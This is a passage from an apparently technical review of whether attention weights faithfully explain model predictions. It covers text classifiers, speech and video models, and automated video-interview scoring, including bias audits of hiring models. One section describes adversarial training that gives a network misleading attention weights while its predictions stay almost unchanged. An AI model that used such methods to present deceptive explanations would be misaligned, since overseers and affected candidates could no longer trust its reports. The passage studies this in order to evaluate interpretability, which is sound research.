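They retrained each network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on notes about anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They argued that a task is a poor test of whether attention explains anything if a network does equally well without attention, so they dropped the news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

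"Attention is not not Explanation" compares the attention weights of eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much the weights vary when nobody tries to change them. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on the notes of patients without diabetes they varied widely even between ordinary training runs. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are therefore less striking.

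They imposed the trained LSTM's attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives the simpler model's F1 score with four sets of weights.

| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
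| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat the simple model's own weights on every dataset, though only by a tiny margin on SST, so they are clearly not arbitrary. However, the LSTM processes the whole review before it sets its weights, so it could put them on negative words whenever it classifies the review as negative. Some of the improvement may come from the weights conveying the LSTM's prediction in this way.

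**Adversarial training.** The last row of the table comes from a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original's predictions with different weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the adversarial network $a$ and the original network $b$. The second term rewards distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ controls how much it counts. Unlike the earlier search, this method must find one set of parameters that works for all the texts.

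The adversarial networks' success varied between datasets. On IMDb, one had an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Yet its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.615, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.693. On the diabetes notes, a similar divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690.

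When $\lambda$ was zero, training rewarded only matching predictions, and the weights also stayed close to the originals, with a divergence of 0.043 on IMDb. Very different weights therefore did not arise by accident on IMDb, but developers can deliberately train a model to display misleading weights while its predictions stay almost the same.

### Which of the original claims survive

The finding that attention agrees only weakly with other measures of importance still holds for recurrent networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that part of the original paper convincing. Serrano and Smith's removal tests also support the finding and don't depend on Kendall's τ.

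A weaker form of the claim that very different attention weights can give the same prediction still holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed it for some classification tasks by training whole networks instead of adjusting the weights separately for each text. They also showed that Jain and Wallace's method had considerably exaggerated how easily this happens. The news datasets cannot be used as evidence for the claim, because attention hardly improved predictions on them.

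The title "Attention is not Explanation" goes too far, because the transfer test shows that trained attention weights contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention is explanation depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful, and warned researchers against expecting "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. A plausible explanation could be enough for a recruiter looking for moments to rewatch, but it is much less useful to a rejected candidate who asks what caused the score.

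### Equal weights before and after training

Making attention weights equal can have very different effects depending on whether researchers do it during or after training. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested both in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. Some networks had equal weights throughout training, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test. Others learned normal attention weights, which the researchers then made equal or shuffled. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for networks with one attention layer.

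| Dataset | Normal accuracy (%) | Equal weights from the start | Made equal after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |

On IMDb and Yelp, a network trained without attention can do nearly as well as one trained with it, but a network trained with attention comes to depend on it. Retraining without attention therefore tests whether a task needs attention, but to test whether a trained model uses its attention weights, one has to change the weights in that model. The HireNet comparison, in which plain averaging did as well as attention on video without context, used retraining, so it tested only whether the task needs attention.

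Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention explains predictions in some tasks but not in others. Giving every word equal weight greatly reduced accuracy in tasks with two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy fell by 41.8 points from 75.7%, even with retraining. They took this as a sign that attention reflects the model's reasoning in such tasks, whereas in single-text tasks it only acts as a gate that lets more or less of each word through.

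The drop is partly due to the networks' design. The second sentence affects the output only through the weights on the first. With equal weights, the network cannot use the second sentence, and its accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three answers would give. This proves that the weights carry essential information, but the same would be true of any network with this design.

They also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people usually said yes for both IMDb reviews and bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories. After the weights were shuffled, the top three words rarely made sense. The network still classified 84% of the sampled reviews correctly, but answered only 24% of the sampled bAbI questions correctly.

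### When hidden states are too similar

Weights can't affect an average much if the things being averaged are nearly the same. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argued that this is what happens in LSTMs. They measured it with "conicity", the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all $m$ hidden states in the text:

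$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\Big(h_i,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j\Big)$$

On a scale where 1 means that all the hidden states point in the same direction, the LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors pointing in random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30. On several datasets, shuffling the attention weights changed the output very little.

The same networks gave punctuation a disproportionate share of attention. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but got 28.6% of the attention. In Amazon reviews, the figures were 10.5% and 34.0%. Mohankumar and colleagues suggested that the hidden state at a full stop may summarise the whole context. If so, a large weight there could be reasonable for the model and mislead readers only because the display shows it on the full stop.

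The proposed remedy adds conicity to the training loss, which pushes the hidden states apart. On Yelp, conicity fell from 0.53 to 0.06, punctuation's share of attention fell to 3.1%, and accuracy hardly changed (from 95.6% to 95.4%). The correlation between attention and integrated gradients rose from 0.40 to 0.79. On many datasets, decisions also changed after fewer of the most heavily weighted states were removed.

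The remedy sometimes made results worse. Accuracy on questions about CNN articles fell from 63.1% to 58.2%, and on SNLI the correlation with integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26.

Conicity is also an imperfect diagnostic, because it is high whenever all the hidden states share a large common component, even if the small differences between them determine the output. The differences that matter for the score are differences in value, in the sense of the earlier algebra. High conicity is a reason to run a shuffling test but can't replace it.

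### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

By 2020 much of the research consisted of counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, thought this unproductive because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so someone will always find an input where it and the model disagree. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

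Their guidelines also advise against testing faithfulness with human judgements or correct labels. By that standard, the transfer test and the accuracy losses that Vashishth and colleagues measured are indirect evidence. Serrano and Smith's tests are more direct, since they compare the model's output before and after removing attention weights.

A graded standard would suit interview displays. A developer could report, for example, that in 80% of answers, deleting the attention peak moved the score more than deleting a random stretch did. That might be enough to help a recruiter choose what to rewatch, but a candidate could not tell from it whether their own answer was among the other 20%.

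### The 2024 defence

Naim and Asher tried to defend attention as an explanation by using the "efficient attention" described earlier, which replaces all the sets of weights that produce the same output with a single set. Their argument is about transformers, but they tested it on the LSTM-type networks and four of the datasets from Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper. Replacing the original weights with efficient ones left the predictions almost unchanged, which follows mathematically from how efficient attention is defined.

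They also reported that the original and adversarial weights led to nearly the same efficient attention. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an adversarial network has its own hidden states and the uniqueness result only covers different weights applied to the same hidden states. Efficient attention was also close to uniform on these tasks, and any two nearly uniform sets of weights are similar.

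Naim and Asher used this near-uniformity to explain why equal weights work so well in text classification. The explanation is sensible, but it undermines displaying attention weights as explanations. If most of a peak disappears once the ineffective part of the weights is removed, the peak did not produce the prediction. Naim and Asher accept that attention may have no causal role in tasks that need little context.

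### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on transformers mostly treats raw attention weights as a starting point that needs further processing or testing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that the weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance, and describes a shift towards changing attention heads and observing the effect. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) adds that weights become more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction to particular words.

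*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two methods that have become standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to allow for information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results across layers. Relevance propagation distributes the prediction backwards through the attention layers and the rest of the network, so that the shares at each layer add up to the same total. Rollout tracks model predictions better than raw attention does, according to *In Transformer We Trust?*, but it uses only attention weights and can't show whether a word raised or lowered a score.

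Other researchers combine attention with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes one such method, Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and ignores negative gradients. A similar product did well in Serrano and Smith's tests. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) instead questions why anyone should use attention as an explanation when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist.

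Some researchers still defend attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a legal model that assigns weights to the sentences of a case. It follows Wiegreffe and Pinter in calling the weights a partial explanation, and supports this by removing the top-weighted sentences and checking how the predictions change. The claim is modest and the test suits it, which is not true of most displays of attention.

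### What carries over to interview models

Of the problems found in text models, mixed hidden states apply most directly to video interviews, because HireNet mixes information between moments just as the LSTMs did between words. Jain and Wallace's results and Serrano and Smith's both suggest that attention would explain scores better in an interview model whose hidden states each covered only a second or two of video.

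Similar hidden states may be a bigger problem in video than in text, because neighbouring quarter-seconds of a face are often almost identical, while neighbouring words usually differ. HireNet's smoothing windows also overlap. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that if two sources supply a transformer with the same content, moving weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. Shuffling HireNet's weights within a three-second smile might therefore not change its output, even if the smile as a whole matters. A fair test would move weight between longer stretches of video.

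The tests that set all attention weights equal or repeat training from different random starts would work on an interview model without adaptation. Hemamou and colleagues had already trained five copies of HireNet, and comparing the copies' attention peaks would have shown whether a candidate's peak reflects the answer or the random start of training.

The numbers from these text experiments do not apply to HireNet. Serrano and Smith thought removing one sentence rarely changed a decision partly because the evidence was spread across the document, which may not be true of an interview answer. HireNet's scores may also be less stable. If many of them lie close to the cut-off, a trivial deletion could reverse a decision. Counting reversals would then overstate the importance of the deleted moments, so the change in score is a safer measure.

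The dramatic results for pairs of texts don't transfer to video interviews. A bAbI question determines which sentence contains the answer, and the networks received the question only through the attention weights. An interview question rarely singles out one moment of the reply, and HireNet also passes the question directly to its later layers.

The diabetes notes suggest that attention might best explain interview scores when a few words nearly settle the verdict, as in the earlier example of a required licence. The weights on a transcript could then be a fairly good guide to the score. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, describe attention as built for problems in which a small part of the input decides the output, and caution that even then an accurate model may not be interpretable. A recruiter's impression of someone's face over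 52 seconds probably doesn't depend on such a small part of the input.

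## Attention compared with other explanations in speech and video models

In the text experiments, researchers deleted words, which can be removed one at a time. Speech and video are continuous, so researchers comparing explanations of models that use them must first decide what it means to remove a moment, and their choice can change the result.

### Removing part of a continuous signal

Deleting one frame of a smile changes little because neighbouring frames are alike. Deleting the whole smile avoids this problem, but the tester has to know where the smile starts and ends.

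The deleted stretch may also need a replacement. In *READ*, a paper on video classifiers, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) removed parts of videos either by filling them with an average value, which keeps the clip's length, or by dropping them, which gives the model a shorter sequence. On one dataset, a change to the settings of their own explanation method improved its score with filling but worsened it with dropping. With filling, the classifier was sometimes more accurate on instructional videos when only some of the top-ranked frames were visible than when it had the whole clip.

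HireNet takes facial measurements as input, so a tester could replace the measurements during an attention peak with the candidate's own averages for that answer. The averages would resemble a calm moment more closely than a blank screen would, although a real face would not stay completely still for four seconds.

Sound raises similar problems. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, warn that crude masking breaks the continuity of speech. Speech models also shorten the audio as they process it, so a display has to convert each internal step back to a time in the recording. In an interview, a one-second error could match a peak in the voice curve to the wrong facial expression. If a tester deletes a smile from the video but leaves the laugh in the soundtrack, a multimodal model may still get the same information.

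### The main alternatives to attention

Occlusion is a deletion test applied to every part of the input in turn. The tester blanks one stretch, runs the model again and records the change in the score. A 52-second answer cut into two-second stretches takes 26 extra runs.

Gradient methods are fast, but they measure how the score changes after a tiny change in the input, and removing a smile is a larger change. Integrated gradients, which HirePreter uses for words, partly corrects for this because it starts from a neutral input.

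Shapley-based methods, such as SHAP, handle repeated cues better than occlusion does. Suppose a candidate smiles twice, and either smile alone raises the score by 0.2, the same amount as both together. Deleting one smile doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives each an effect of zero. A Shapley method averages each smile's effect over every order in which the two could be added. The first smile added contributes 0.2 and the second contributes nothing, so each gets 0.1.

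The number of combinations of segments doubles with every extra segment. *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) cuts videos into eight segments, which gives 256 combinations. HireNet's 206 steps would give about 10<sup>62</sup>, so a Shapley method would have to sample them or use longer segments. Cutting a 52-second answer into eight would make each segment 6.5 seconds long, longer than most of HireNet's peaks.

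Attention rollout, described earlier, combines the attention weights of successive layers without using gradients. Gradient-weighted attention adds them. Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerLens*, extended one such method to video. In each layer it computes

$$\bar{A} = \text{average over heads of } \max\Big(0,\; A \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\Big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

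Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $f$ is the model's output for one class, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. $R$ accumulates the results from layer to layer.

In the one-layer pooling model from the earlier algebra, the product of weight and gradient is the moment's contribution to the score. But the formula replaces every negative product with zero. In an interview display, this would hide the moments that lowered the candidate's score, so a developer should keep the negative products.

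Attention's main practical advantage is speed. Wang and Liu needed 0.16 seconds to explain a clip with attention, 5.59 seconds with SHAP and 46.83 seconds with LIME. The difference matters for live video, but much less for hiring. If an interview model ran at a similar speed, SHAP could explain five answers from each of 300 candidates in under two and a half hours.

### Raw attention against its rivals in speech recognition

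The most direct comparison comes from speech recognition. Ranjan and colleagues presented their method, LEAF-X, at the Interspeech 2026 conference, and tested it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and Canary-Qwen, which combines a speech encoder with a language model. For each word or part of a word in the transcript, an explanation divides credit among the audio frames. They then removed the top-ranked frames step by step and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. Lower scores on their normalised scale are better.

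| Explanation | Whisper | Canary-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Relevance propagation through attention layers | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The scores vary by about 0.03 to 0.07 between runs on Whisper, so raw attention and occlusion are effectively tied. Raw attention's lead over SHAP and LIME is more convincing, as is LEAF-X's lead over raw attention. A second measure, which compares each explanation with the model's response to random changes in the audio, puts the eight methods in the same order. Ranjan and colleagues call their measures proxies and did not test the explanations on users.

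LEAF-X makes four adjustments to raw attention. It favours attention heads that concentrate on a few frames, combines layers by rollout, multiplies the weights by the size of their gradients, and gives more influence to layers whose removal hurts the prediction. The first adjustment uses each head's entropy $H$, a measure of how widely it spreads its weights $a_t$ over the $T$ frames:

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \log a_t, \qquad w = \Big(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

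A head that spreads its weight evenly over all frames gets $w = 0$, and one that puts all its weight on a single frame gets $w = 1$. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the method separates the two kinds of head. This adjustment mattered most. Without it, the Whisper score was 0.57, almost the same as for raw attention.

HireNet could hardly benefit from LEAF-X because the network computes only one set of attention weights per answer, so there are no heads to choose between and no attention layers to combine. Of LEAF-X's four adjustments, only the gradient would still affect the ranking of moments. LEAF-X uses the gradient's absolute value, which gives the size of a contribution but not its direction.

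Choosing which attention heads to show could matter more for the newer interview scorers built on transformers. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) switched off attention heads in the video model V-JEPA. Removing the most important quarter of its 384 heads lowered accuracy at recognising actions by 34.3 percentage points, while removing the least important quarter raised it by 3.9. A display that averages all the heads therefore includes many that the model can do without. A head's properties, such as how its weights were distributed, predicted its importance only modestly, so a head with concentrated weights is not necessarily important.

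### Finding the important moment in a video

Analysing facial video is closer to scoring a video interview than recognising speech is. In *When, Where, and Why*, Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a multimodal language model to recognise appearance, actions such as laughing, and emotions in clips of faces. To find the key moment, they multiplied the gradient by the model's representation of each frame and smoothed the resulting curve over three time scales. A frame counted as the peak only if it ranked high on all three.

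They then tested whether the model's decision depended on the peak frame. Blurring that frame changed the decision 1.28 to 1.76 times as often as blurring a random frame from the same clip. Blurring the 10% of the peak frame's area that received the most attention changed the decision 1.44 to 1.93 times as often as blurring random areas of the same size.

The ratios show that the method beats chance, but not how often the decision changed. A ratio of 1.5 could mean that it changed in 60 clips out of 100 instead of 40, or in 3 instead of 2. Some of the attributes, such as black hair, are visible throughout a clip, so no single moment should matter much. The researchers trained the model on only eight frames per video. If the test also used eight, blurring one removed an eighth of the input, whereas one step of a typical HireNet answer is about half a percent of the answer.

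The choice of time scale also affected which moments ranked highest. Rank correlations between curves at different scales averaged only 0.39 to 0.46. HireNet's peaks might also move if its half-second smoothing window were longer.

In this study, the researchers discarded the lowest 70% of attention weights in each layer and combined the layers by rollout. The results support using attention processed this way to find important areas within a frame. The researchers did not test whether attention can find the important moment in a video.

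Trędowicz and colleagues compared several ways of ranking whole frames, but not attention, because their classifier, VideoMamba, has no attention weights. It works more like HireNet's recurrent layers, updating a vector at each step. Their method, READ, calculates what each frame added to this vector and how much of that remains when the classifier uses it. The calculation is exact within a layer, because for a given clip the vector is a sum with one term per position, but it is approximate across layers.

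The table shows how well each method ranked frames in the small version of VideoMamba. The score is the area under the confidence curve when the top-ranked frames are added first, minus the area when they are removed first. A higher score means a better ranking.

| Method | Hand actions (SSv2) | Human actions (Kinetics-400) | Instructional videos (COIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 |
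| Layer-CAM (activations and gradients) | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 |
| MambaLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 |

All four methods beat random order, and the two designed for this kind of network did best. All four ranked areas within a frame better than they ranked frames. READ, for example, scored 0.364 to 0.467 within frames. A likely reason is that frames repeat much of the same content. This would affect interviews at least as much, since a candidate's face changes less from one second to the next than a cooking demonstration does.

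COIN also marks when each step of a task happens. READ's top-ranked frame fell within the marked step in 53–59% of clips, compared with 44–52% for a random frame, so even the best method in this comparison was only moderately better than chance at finding the right moment.

HireNet's gates depend on the vector itself as well as on the new measurements, so READ's formula would not be exact for it. Trędowicz and colleagues mention REAT, a 2019 method that splits the predictions of gated recurrent networks into a sum of contributions. A developer looking for an alternative to HireNet's attention curve could start with REAT.

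### Peaks that come from position

Some explanation methods favour certain frame positions whatever the video shows. On Kinetics-400, Layer-CAM ranked the first frame highest in 86.7% of clips and MambaLRP did so in 67.0%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. READ reduced the share to 28.0%. The bias arises because VideoMamba processes the clip backwards as well as forwards. In the backward pass, the first frame enters the vector last, so its information has decayed least when the vector reaches the classifier.

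Trędowicz and colleagues confirmed this by giving the classifier random noise. Noise has no content to explain, so an unbiased method's scores should show no trend over time. For the model trained on hand actions, the correlation between a frame's score and its position was −0.72 with MambaLRP and 0.07 with READ.

The same test would help explain why HireNet's peaks cluster at the beginning and end of an answer. A researcher could feed the trained network random facial measurements and plot the average attention curve. If the peaks still appeared at the edges, the network would be producing them even though the input contained no turn-taking or reaching for the mouse. Kataria and colleagues used a complementary check, replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones layer by layer. Their importance curves no longer resembled the originals, so the curves depended on what the model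 had learned. If attention curves kept their shape after the same replacement, they would mostly reflect the network's design.

### Weak and missing evaluations

Other comparisons seem relevant to frame importance but are hard to interpret. Elsharkawi and colleagues had annotators mark the evidence for events such as goals and fouls in 200 football clips, then measured how much the frames highlighted by gradient-weighted attention overlapped with the marked frames. Two specialised models classified 62.5% and 66.0% of events correctly, but their overlap was about 15%. A general model with no attention over time had an overlap of 28.7%, although it classified 7.5% of events correctly. The researchers concluded that the specialised models rely on broadcast cues instead of the event itself.

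That may be true, but the measure favours explanations that highlight many frames. The annotators marked about 37% of all frames, so highlighting every frame would give an overlap of about 37%, higher than any of the three models achieved. The general model may have done well simply because its scores varied little over time. An explanation with low overlap could still be faithful, since a model may really recognise a goal from the scoreboard.

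Wang and Liu tested raw attention more directly, on 12,000 videos of human actions. They averaged the weights in the last layer of a video transformer and found that the highlights flickered from frame to frame and often spread over the whole picture. Setting the lower weights to zero raised attention's faithfulness score from 0.190 to 0.844, above SHAP's 0.769. However, their printed formula gives higher scores when removing the highlighted parts changes the prediction less, the opposite of what they say it measures, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods. The flicker still matters, because a recruiter may mistake random movement in the highlights for something meaningful.

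Many studies do not measure faithfulness. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 papers, published between January 2020 and January 2024, on explaining attention-based models that take several types of input. Attention was the most common basis for the explanations. Only 18 papers evaluated faithfulness, one tested robustness, and three measured people's judgements quantitatively. About 37 relied at least partly on qualitative checks, such as whether an example looked sensible. The original HireNet paper's display of a few attention peaks was typical of this field.

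### From recognition to interview scoring

In speech recognition, raw attention was about as faithful as occlusion and more faithful than SHAP and LIME, but less faithful than methods that combined attention with gradients. Gradients also did better than attention in Serrano and Smith's text experiments on networks with mixed hidden states. None of these studies gives a usable ranking that includes raw attention for identifying when important moments occur in a video. A developer who can plot an interview model's attention weights can also compute their gradients, so there is little reason to show the weights alone.

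Attention probably has an easier task in speech recognition than in interview scoring, because a spoken word occupies a short, definite stretch of audio, while an interview score isn't tied to one. The recogniser has to find that stretch to transcribe the word. Because the timing of each word was known, Ranjan and colleagues could check their explanations against it.

Attention to the same sounds also differs between the two tasks. In an example from Ranjan and colleagues, LEAF-X gave little weight to a filled pause and much more to the word after it, which makes sense for transcription. HireNet's attention curves for voice peaked at such disfluencies. A test on Whisper can't show whether those peaks explain a candidate's score, because speech recognition doesn't require judging hesitation.

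Facial emotion recognition is a closer match to interview scoring, since it uses similar movements and its labels are also open to dispute. But a recruiter's opinion can build up over several minutes, whereas an emotion may appear in a single expression. No ranking of moments explains such a gradual opinion well, whether it comes from attention or another method.

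## Bias and validity problems that attention curves can miss

Ranking moments explains a gradually formed opinion poorly, and the effect of a constant feature even worse. A candidate's skin colour, accent, microphone and bookshelf stay the same throughout an answer. If one of these shifts the score equally at every moment, there is no reason for the attention curve to peak anywhere.

### One curve, two scores

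The answer in the earlier worked example had three moments: a greeting (A), a muddled explanation (B) and a good example from an earlier job (C). Suppose a second candidate does exactly the same things in front of a better camera, and the model has learned to favour the measurements such a camera produces, so it adds 0.5 to the value of every moment.

| | Weight, both candidates | Value, first candidate | Value, second candidate |
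|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Score | | −0.24 | 0.26 |
| Probability | | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the first candidate fails and the second passes, but their curves are identical. Softmax would cancel an equal rise in every raw attention score, but a shift $c$ in every value goes straight through to the score:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t (z_t + c) + b = s + c$$

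A deletion test also misses the camera's effect if the tester rescales the remaining weights. How much the score changes when a moment is deleted depends on how far that moment's value is from the answer's average, and the camera raises the value and the average by the same amount. Deleting B therefore raises each candidate's score by 0.75.

Signed contributions do better, as long as their zero point comes from many candidates. Their sum would be 0.5 higher for the second candidate, but they would divide that 0.5 according to attention, with 0.30 going to A, 0.15 to B and 0.05 to C. A recruiter might conclude that the second candidate gave a much better greeting, although the two greetings were the same.

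In HireNet the cancellation would not be exact, because the hidden states pass through a tanh function before they become raw attention scores, and the recurrent gates can respond to a constant input in complicated ways. A better camera might therefore change the shape of the curve somewhat. That would hardly help a recruiter, who sees only one curve per answer and has no curve from a worse camera to compare it with.

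A model's input determines which constant features of an interview answer can affect the score. HireNet's video model receives facial measurements, so a bookshelf in the background can't affect it directly, but a camera placed too low can change the measured angle of the head for the whole answer. Skin colour could matter if the face tracker works less well on some skin tones. A voice model's input is affected by accent, pitch and microphone quality. A model that processes whole video frames can use anything in the picture.

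### Problems a curve can reveal

Some unfair influences occur only at certain moments in an interview. If attention peaks when OpenFace loses track of a face, as some of HireNet's peaks may do, anyone watching those moments can see that the model is responding to a hand or a shadow. An auditor could also compare how often this happens to candidates with darker and lighter skin.

Stuttering is a harder case. HireNet's voice curves peaked at false starts and restarted sentences, so a single block or repetition would probably produce a peak, and a reviewer who knew the candidate stuttered would have good reason to investigate. The curve would not show whether the stutter lowered the score. Each peak also gets lower the more the person stutters. Suppose each disfluent step has a raw attention score 1.4 above the rest. In an answer of 206 steps, a single disfluent step gets four times the uniform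 weight. If 100 steps are disfluent, each gets only 1.6 times the uniform weight, because all the steps share a fixed total.

So a suspicious peak is worth following up, but a flat curve is no evidence that the model treated the candidate fairly.

### Attributes that predict human ratings

Constant attributes can enter a model through its labels. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* that human biases in training data are still a problem for automated hiring. In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the problem in video interviews. They split 1,887 answers, probably from the same collection that HirePreter was trained on, into above and below average according to the raters' scores.

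Two other people then coded nine attributes of each candidate: how much of the room was visible, what was on the wall, gender, attractiveness, race, age, weight, facial marks and accent. Each candidate had one set of codes for all eight answers, so the codes contained nothing about what the candidate said or did in any of them.

A support vector machine predicted above-average answers from these codes alone with an F1 of 0.748, and a random forest reached 0.742. A neural network with an attention layer reached 0.727 using the actual words, voice and facial behaviour. Labelling every answer above average would give 0.675.

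I doubt that bias explains most of this result. Leong and colleagues split the data by answer, so the same people appeared in the training and test sets. The nine codes together come close to identifying a person, so a classifier could memorise that the person with a given combination usually gets good ratings. The results for logistic regression, the weakest classifier in the study, support this suspicion. It adds up a separate effect for each attribute and is much worse at memorising combinations. Its published precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 57%, compared with 74% for the support vector machine and 51% for calling everything above average. If raters had consistently marked people down for an accent or a cluttered wall, logistic regression should have found more of the pattern. Leong and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and left open whether it would hold for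 new candidates.

They also checked whether the neural network's predictions followed the attributes, and found almost no agreement. The highest value was 0.04, for gender, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only mildly reassuring, because the statistic they used, Cohen's kappa, measures how often two people choose the same label and is an odd choice for comparing different kinds of label, such as "Hispanic" and "above average". Comparing the network's average score for each group would have been simpler and more informative.

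Auditing a model for accent bias is also difficult because listeners can disagree about who has an accent. In this study, the two coders agreed almost perfectly on gender (0.99) but poorly on accent (0.32). An audit that relies on one listener's judgment of accent will mix the groups it compares, so it would be better to ask candidates about their language background.

### Comparing groups of candidates

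A group comparison needs scores from many people, and it can detect bias whether or not the cause varies over time. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) made a careful comparison in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*. They collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly students, and had at least three trained raters judge how hirable each person was. They selected 262 women and 262 men whose ratings were nearly equal on average. Picking the top 10% by human rating would have selected women and men at the same rate, so a gap in the model's choices could not simply reflect a gap in the ratings.

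The models were random forests, which received summary statistics such as the median and range of each measurement, averaged over a person's answers. This input has no time axis, so any bias in the models came from properties of the interview as a whole.

| Input | Rank correlation with human ratings | Correlation for women minus men | Adverse impact ratio | How well the input predicts gender (AUC) |
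|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The adverse impact ratio is the selection rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. Here, candidates with the top 10% of scores count as selected. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The ratio was below 0.8 in 99 of 100 trials for the face and movement model, and in 73 for the combined model.

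Those counts overstate the certainty, because every trial used the same 524 people and varied only how the researchers divided them and trained the models. Picking 52 of these people at random would give an average ratio of about 0.82 and break the four-fifths rule 46% of the time, so the combined model's 0.76 could easily be due to chance. The 0.52 for face and movement is much harder to attribute to chance, since random picks would produce a ratio that low at most about 3% of the time. The differences in correlation are also uncertain, with a standard error of around 0.09.

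I find the accuracy column the most useful part of the table because it shows that adding voice and face to words raised the correlation by only 0.01. An employer would be accepting a serious risk of bias from the video for almost no gain in accuracy.

Booth and colleagues also tried removing the information that revealed gender. They trained a model to predict gender, discarded the ten features it relied on most, and repeated this until the predictions were no better than chance. About two-thirds of the 5,653 word features remained, but only 8 of the 125 voice features and almost none of the 250 visual ones. With the remaining features, the combined model's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.38, the difference between women and men disappeared, and the adverse impact ratio rose to 0.87. *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment* (2024) changed the training method instead,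 and reports narrowing the gap in accuracy between groups by up to 0.11 on interviews from the Educational Testing Service.

Group comparisons only work for attributes that somebody has recorded, and most personnel files don't record attractiveness. HireVue's *Beauty Bias* describes training a network to predict how attractive people would find a candidate, so that the company could study the effect of attractiveness on human decisions and on its own algorithms. HireVue says it has used the network only for research. The approach could extend to lighting or sound quality, which software can estimate from each recording.

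### Changing one thing in the recording

A group comparison can show that candidates with bookshelves behind them get higher scores, but those candidates may also give better answers. A tester can isolate the effect of the background by changing it and keeping the answer the same.

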